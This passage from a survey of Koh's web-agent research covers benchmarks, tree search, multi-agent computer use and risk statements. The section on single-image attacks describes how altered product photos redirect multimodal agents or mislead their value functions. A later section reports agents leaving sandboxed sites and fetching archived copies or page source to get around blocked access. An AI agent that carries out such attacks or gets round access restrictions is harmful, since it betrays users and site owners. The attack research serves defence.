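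Other errors favour the agent. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) reports fixing scoring code that had counted failures as successes, along with code that mishandled punctuation, number formats and time zones. Changes an agent makes to a site can also carry over into later tasks. In the wish-list task above, a green polo shirt left by an earlier run might earn the point. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) found that six successes in its own experiments came from such leftovers. Its agents also left the forum for the public internet on 1% to 2% of steps, so the sites aren't always as sealed off as intended.

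The tasks are also less varied than a reader might expect from their number. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes the sites as realistic but notes that many tasks differ only in details such as the item or the price. Koh and colleagues reported 314 templates, while a later count was 233. The lower figure may be closer, since the human study used 230 tasks, one from each template.

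The later count comes from *WebArena-Pro*, a benchmark that Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues published in November 2026. It addresses several of these problems. It has 300 tasks, each with its own template, on 20 self-hosted applications modelled on services such as Slack, Spotify and Airbnb, and it resets the applications before every task. Some tasks require the agent to listen to audio or watch video, which VisualWebArena did not test.

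Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 did best on WebArena-Pro, each completing 62.3% of the tasks. The best result with a simpler standard agent was 30.3%, but Kerboua and colleagues got that result using other models, so the software around the model may explain only part of the difference.

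## Later agent research: planning, attacks and long tasks

The first agents on VisualWebArena chose one action at a time and had no systematic way to recover from a bad one. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets an agent try several actions on a website, compare the results, and return to an earlier page if a route looks poor.

### Tree search: trying actions before choosing

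The search works as follows:

1. The program samples 20 responses from the language model for the current page and keeps the five most common actions.
2. It carries out each action on the site and puts the resulting pages in a queue. At first, each new page has the score of the page it came from.
3. It takes the page with the highest score from the queue and gives it a score of its own.
4. If that score is high enough, or the program has examined 20 pages, it goes to the best page found so far. Otherwise it proposes five actions from the new page and continues, up to five actions deep.
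5. To reach a page on another branch, it resets the site and replays the actions that led there. The browser's back button could lose typed text or the scroll position.

The score comes from a value function, which estimates how close a page is to completing the task. Here it is GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, with the request, the screenshots so far and the actions taken as its input. The program samples 20 judgments and averages them:

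v = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₀) / 20

Each r is 1 if GPT-4o judges the task complete, 0.5 if it judges the agent to be on the right track, and 0 otherwise. Four judgments of "complete", ten of "on track" and six of "failed" give the page a score of 0.45.

One shopping task was to add two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. Without search, the agent added the first, went back to the homepage and got lost. With search, it abandoned the routes that failed, typed a new query and found the second can.

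Search raised GPT-4o's success rate on VisualWebArena from 18.9% to 26.4%, a relative gain of 39.7% and a record at the time. On WebArena, the rate rose from 15.0% to 19.2%. The agent with search beat the agent without it despite being limited to five actions per task instead of 30. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, gained even more on VisualWebArena, from 7.6% to 16.7%.

Search worked much better when the scoring was more accurate. On a sample of 200 tasks, the agent completed 24.5% without search, 28.5% with a single GPT-4o judgment per page, and 37.0% with the average of 20 judgments. With the benchmark's own scoring code as the value function, it reached 43.5%, so it still failed most tasks even when the program could recognise success perfectly. The success rate from making several complete attempts and picking the best one levelled off at about 30%.

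Search is slow because it can need up to 20 times as many calls to the language model. A more basic problem is that some actions can't be undone. The program can reset a benchmark's copy of a shop, but on a real site it might place an order while exploring. Koh and colleagues suggest blocking such actions with fixed rules or a classifier, or training a world model so that the agent can explore in simulation. Koh had already used a world model in this way with Pathdreamer.

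These scores are now out of date. *WebOperator* (2025) describes a tree search with safer backtracking that completed 54.6% of WebArena's tasks using GPT-4o, compared with Koh's 19.2%. Search probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because agents with carefully designed inputs had already reached 45.7% without search.

### Attacks through a single image

Web agents read content that other people have put on the page. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents* (2024) studied an attacker who controls only one image, such as a seller who can change the photo of their own product. The changes are too small for a shopper to notice. Chen Henry Wu was the first author and Koh the second, followed by Salakhutdinov, Fried and Aditi Raghunathan.

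The team wrote 200 tasks on VisualWebArena's sites, each with a goal for the user and a conflicting one for the attacker. Some attacks were meant to make the agent misjudge what it saw, such as the number of plants in a planter. Others were meant to give it a different job, such as leaving a good review.

The attacks' success depended on how the agent handled images. Many agents at the time used a small separate model to caption images for the main model. With GPT-4V as the main model, attacks on this set-up made the agent misjudge what it saw in 75% of cases and switch tasks in 57%. Attacks meant to cause misjudgment succeeded 43% of the time when GPT-4V wrote its own captions and 21% when there were no captions. These rates apply to tasks the best agent could usually complete, because it is hard to measure an attack's effect on tasks the agent would fail anyway.

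The agent completed 82% of users' goals with the separate captioner and 60% without captions, so removing captions as a defence made it much worse at its normal work. When the team asked GPT-4V to describe the images altered to mislead the captioner, it was right 95% of the time. As part of the agent, however, it usually relied on the false caption rather than the picture.

Wu and colleagues propose three principles for defence. Developers should check an agent's components against each other, give text from vulnerable components less authority than the user's instructions, and measure resistance to attack whenever they measure performance.

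The later conference version, *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024), on which Koh is third of six authors, tested several defences on a GPT-4o agent that attackers could redirect 31% of the time. Warnings in the model's instructions didn't help, and having another model paraphrase the page's text lowered the rate only to 27.5%. Comparing every image with its caption brought the rate close to zero, but this required many more model calls, and a different attack could still target the check.

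The team also attacked Koh's tree search. When the value function received clean captions, it rejected some of the harmful actions, and the attacks' success rate fell from 31% to 26%. When the altered image also misled the value function, the rate rose to 38%. Extra test-time compute can therefore make an agent safer or less safe, depending on whether the attacker can manipulate the component that judges its actions. These figures are for models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may resist the same attacks better. GPT-4o already resisted them much better than GPT-4V, for which the rate was 67%.

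### Odysseys: long tasks from browsing histories

Tree search helped most on tasks of medium length. The best models later scored close to the maximum on many short web benchmarks. Odysseys, published in April 2026, was Koh and Jang's attempt to test agents on longer tasks across several live websites.

Jang and colleagues recruited 248 people in the US and UK, who let a program read their Chrome histories and described what they had been doing. This produced 2,380 browsing sessions, of which 696 were clear, feasible and good enough to keep. GPT-5.4 joined related sessions into longer tasks, 90 of which are in the benchmark. The researchers wrote 30 more tasks based on their own searches and selected 80 hard ones that GPT-5.4 had expanded from single sessions. The tasks mostly reflect real users' interests, but many of the long sequences are constructed and may never have been done in one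 sitting.

In one task, the agent has to find exactly ten knee surgeons in New York whose official profiles mention certain operations. It must list them in a spreadsheet, leave all ten profiles open in tabs, and summarise which hospitals appear most often.

A single pass or fail reveals little about a job like this, so each task has a rubric that lists separate requirements, 6.1 on average. A language model checks each requirement against the agent's actions and screenshots. The success rate counts only tasks in which the agent met every requirement, while a second score gives partial credit.

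To test this method, people graded 120 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. The team measured agreement using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often two graders agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The rubric method scored 0.849 on whether a run had fully succeeded, compared with 0.508 for an existing judge that gives one verdict on the whole run. The gap is large, even though the comparison somewhat favours the rubrics because the human graders used them too.

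Opus 4.6 did best, completing 44.5% of the tasks. Its success rate was 97.8% on easy tasks, 71.7% on medium ones and 11.0% on hard ones. GPT-5.4 completed 33.5% overall.

The 44.5% depends heavily on a limit of 100 steps. With 200 steps, Opus 4.6 completed 76.5%, so many of its failures in the main test were unfinished work. Often it had kept researching without writing the document the user wanted. The extra steps didn't help Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba, which solved one of 76 hard tasks in 100 steps and no more in the next 100.

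Time matters to users as well, and 100 steps took Opus 4.6 about half an hour. The benchmark therefore has an efficiency measure:

Efficiency = (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ/nᵢ

For each of the N tasks, sᵢ is the share of requirements met and nᵢ is the number of steps. An agent that meets 80% of the requirements in 80 steps scores 1% on that task. GPT-5.4 had the best average, 1.15%, partly because it issued about two actions per step. Opus 4.6 averaged 1.06%. The measure is misleading without the success rate, since GPT-5.4 mini scored 1.12% while completing only 10.5% of the tasks.

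Koh had smaller roles in two other benchmarks. He was fourth of seven authors on OmniACT, a 2024 dataset for desktop and web agents, which Raghav Kapoor led. Koh was fifth of six on iOSWorld (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026), which has 133 tasks across 26 iPhone apps filled with one fictional person's data. The best agent completed 52% of the tasks.

### Multi-agent computer use: dividing the work

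Some Odysseys tasks have many similar parts, such as planning a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums. Both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 got stuck collecting schedules for that task. Jang and colleagues suggested that several agents working together might do better. Two months later, Koh and colleagues tested this idea in *Multi-Agent Computer Use*.

A manager, which is a language model, divides the request into subtasks and arranges them in a directed acyclic graph. An arrow from one subtask to another means the second has to wait for the first. The arrows never form a loop, so the subtasks can always be put in a workable order. When asked to put details of five Hong Kong restaurants in a spreadsheet, the manager created five separate searches, all leading to one subtask that fills in the spreadsheet.

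Up to four agents work at once, each on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer. When an agent finishes, the manager receives its answer, its latest screenshots and a list of changed files. The manager can then add, remove or rewrite subtasks, cancel one that is running, and pass files to later agents. At the end, it combines the results into a final answer.

These revisions are important because the first plan is often wrong. In one case, an agent tried to change a document's font to Times New Roman and found that the computer didn't have it. The manager added a subtask to install the font and then try applying it again. On 36 OSWorld tasks, a small model completed 25.0% alone and 27.8% with a plan that the manager couldn't change. With up to ten revisions, it completed 58.3%.

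For the main experiments, the team used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, for every agent that operated a computer. They ran it alone, then with a second copy of itself as manager, and then with the stronger Opus 4.6 as manager:

| Benchmark | Alone | Same model as manager | Opus 4.6 as manager | Median minutes: alone | Median minutes: Opus manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 43.8% | 44.9% | 48.5% | 26.6 | 21.4 |
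| Online-Mind2Web | 52.2% | 52.4% | 55.6% | 18.5 | 33.6 |
| WebTailBench-v2 | 20.8% | 23.8% | 29.5% | 39.0 | 55.2 |
| Odysseys | 8.5% | 32.0% | 34.0% | 162.4 | 110.3 |

The multi-agent system was slower on two web-agent benchmarks, Online-Mind2Web and WebTailBench-v2, partly because the manager takes time to revise its plans. Many Online-Mind2Web tasks also have steps that must happen in order, so working in parallel helps less.

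A stronger manager explains little of the improvement on Odysseys. The system gained 23.5 of the 25.5 points with the same small model as manager. On the other three benchmarks, most of the gain appeared only with Opus 4.6 as manager. Dividing the work seems to help when a task has many independent parts, while a better planner is the main help on more ordinary tasks.

The multi-agent system also does more work in total, so Koh and colleagues compared it with repeated attempts by one agent. The single agent could try each task up to eight times, and the benchmark's scoring code stopped it once it succeeded. This favoured the single agent, since a real user has no such code. The multi-agent system still did better for the same number of actions, up to about 200, after which both levelled off. However, the test used the small set of OSWorld tasks, and the multi-agent system had Opus 4.6 as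 manager while the single agent used a much weaker model. The test doesn't show how much of the Odysseys gain comes from teamwork and how much from extra computation.

### A later test of the multi-agent system

Researchers from Scale AI and two universities soon ran Koh's system. In *Spine-Branch Coordination for Multi-agent Computer Use*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out that a program can copy a virtual machine but can't merge two. If one agent has a route open on a map and another has campsite pages open, a third agent can inherit only one of those machines and has to rebuild whatever was on the other.

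Their alternative keeps one main sequence of subtasks, each of which continues on the machine the previous subtask used. Side agents gather information in parallel and hand over only text or files. On Odysseys, Qwen3.6-27B completed 24.0% of tasks alone, 28.5% with Koh's system and 44.0% with the new system.

With Qwen3.7-Plus, a stronger model, the figures were 55.0%, 50.5% and 67.0%. The single agent and Koh's system had almost equal partial-credit scores, 74.0% and 73.2%. Koh's system therefore probably didn't harm the stronger model's work much, but it didn't help either, and it cost nearly five times as much per task. It did help GPT-5.4 mini, whose score rose from 42.0% to 58.5%.

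The test may be a little unfair to Koh's system, since Zhang and colleagues allowed it five revisions per task and Koh's team had allowed ten. But it also casts doubt on the size of the original gain, because a weak baseline makes any improvement look larger. Qwen3.6-27B alone scored 24.0% in this test and only 8.5% in Koh's experiments, and Koh's team acknowledged that they couldn't reproduce the published performance of the earlier Qwen3.5 models.

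Scores on Odysseys also vary widely between research teams. Jang's team measured 10.5% for GPT-5.4 mini alone, while Zhang's measured 42.0%, both with 100 steps. Zhang's best result, 67.0%, can't be ranked against the 76.5% that Opus 4.6 reached alone with 200 steps.

Both teams found that dividing the work isn't always worthwhile. On 65 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, a newer desktop benchmark, Zhang's system did worse than a single agent, mainly because 21 runs exceeded the time limit. Zhang and colleagues judged only about 18% of the benchmark's tasks worth dividing.

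### Statements on risk

Koh's papers on tree search, Odysseys and multi-agent computer use each include a discussion of risks signed by the whole team. The teams present their agents as research tools that aren't ready for real accounts or websites. They warn about phishing, the collection of personal data and the loss of jobs that consist mainly of routine computer work, but also expect benefits for people with disabilities.

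In the Odysseys tests, Opus 4.6 sometimes fetched an archived copy from the Wayback Machine when a site blocked access, and GPT-5.4 read a page's source code when the page failed to load. These methods helped with harmless tasks, but Jang and colleagues note that agents could also use them to get around access restrictions.

The multi-agent system adds a privacy risk because screenshots and files from every machine, which could include passwords or private documents, pass through the manager. Koh and colleagues recommend limiting what the manager receives and how long the system keeps it. They also call for human approval before any action that is hard to reverse.

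As safeguards, the tree search paper proposes having the value function reject dangerous actions, and the multi-agent paper proposes letting the manager refuse a subtask or stop an agent. However, the attack study Koh worked on suggests that an altered image could mislead the value function. A manager that relies on screenshots and reports from its agents may have the same weakness. The multi-agent experiments measured only how well the system completed tasks, so they did not test the manager as a safeguard.

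Statements like these are weak evidence of what any one author thinks, because conferences often ask for them. No personal statement by Koh on AI alignment or governance was found, though he may have discussed these subjects in a talk or on social media.
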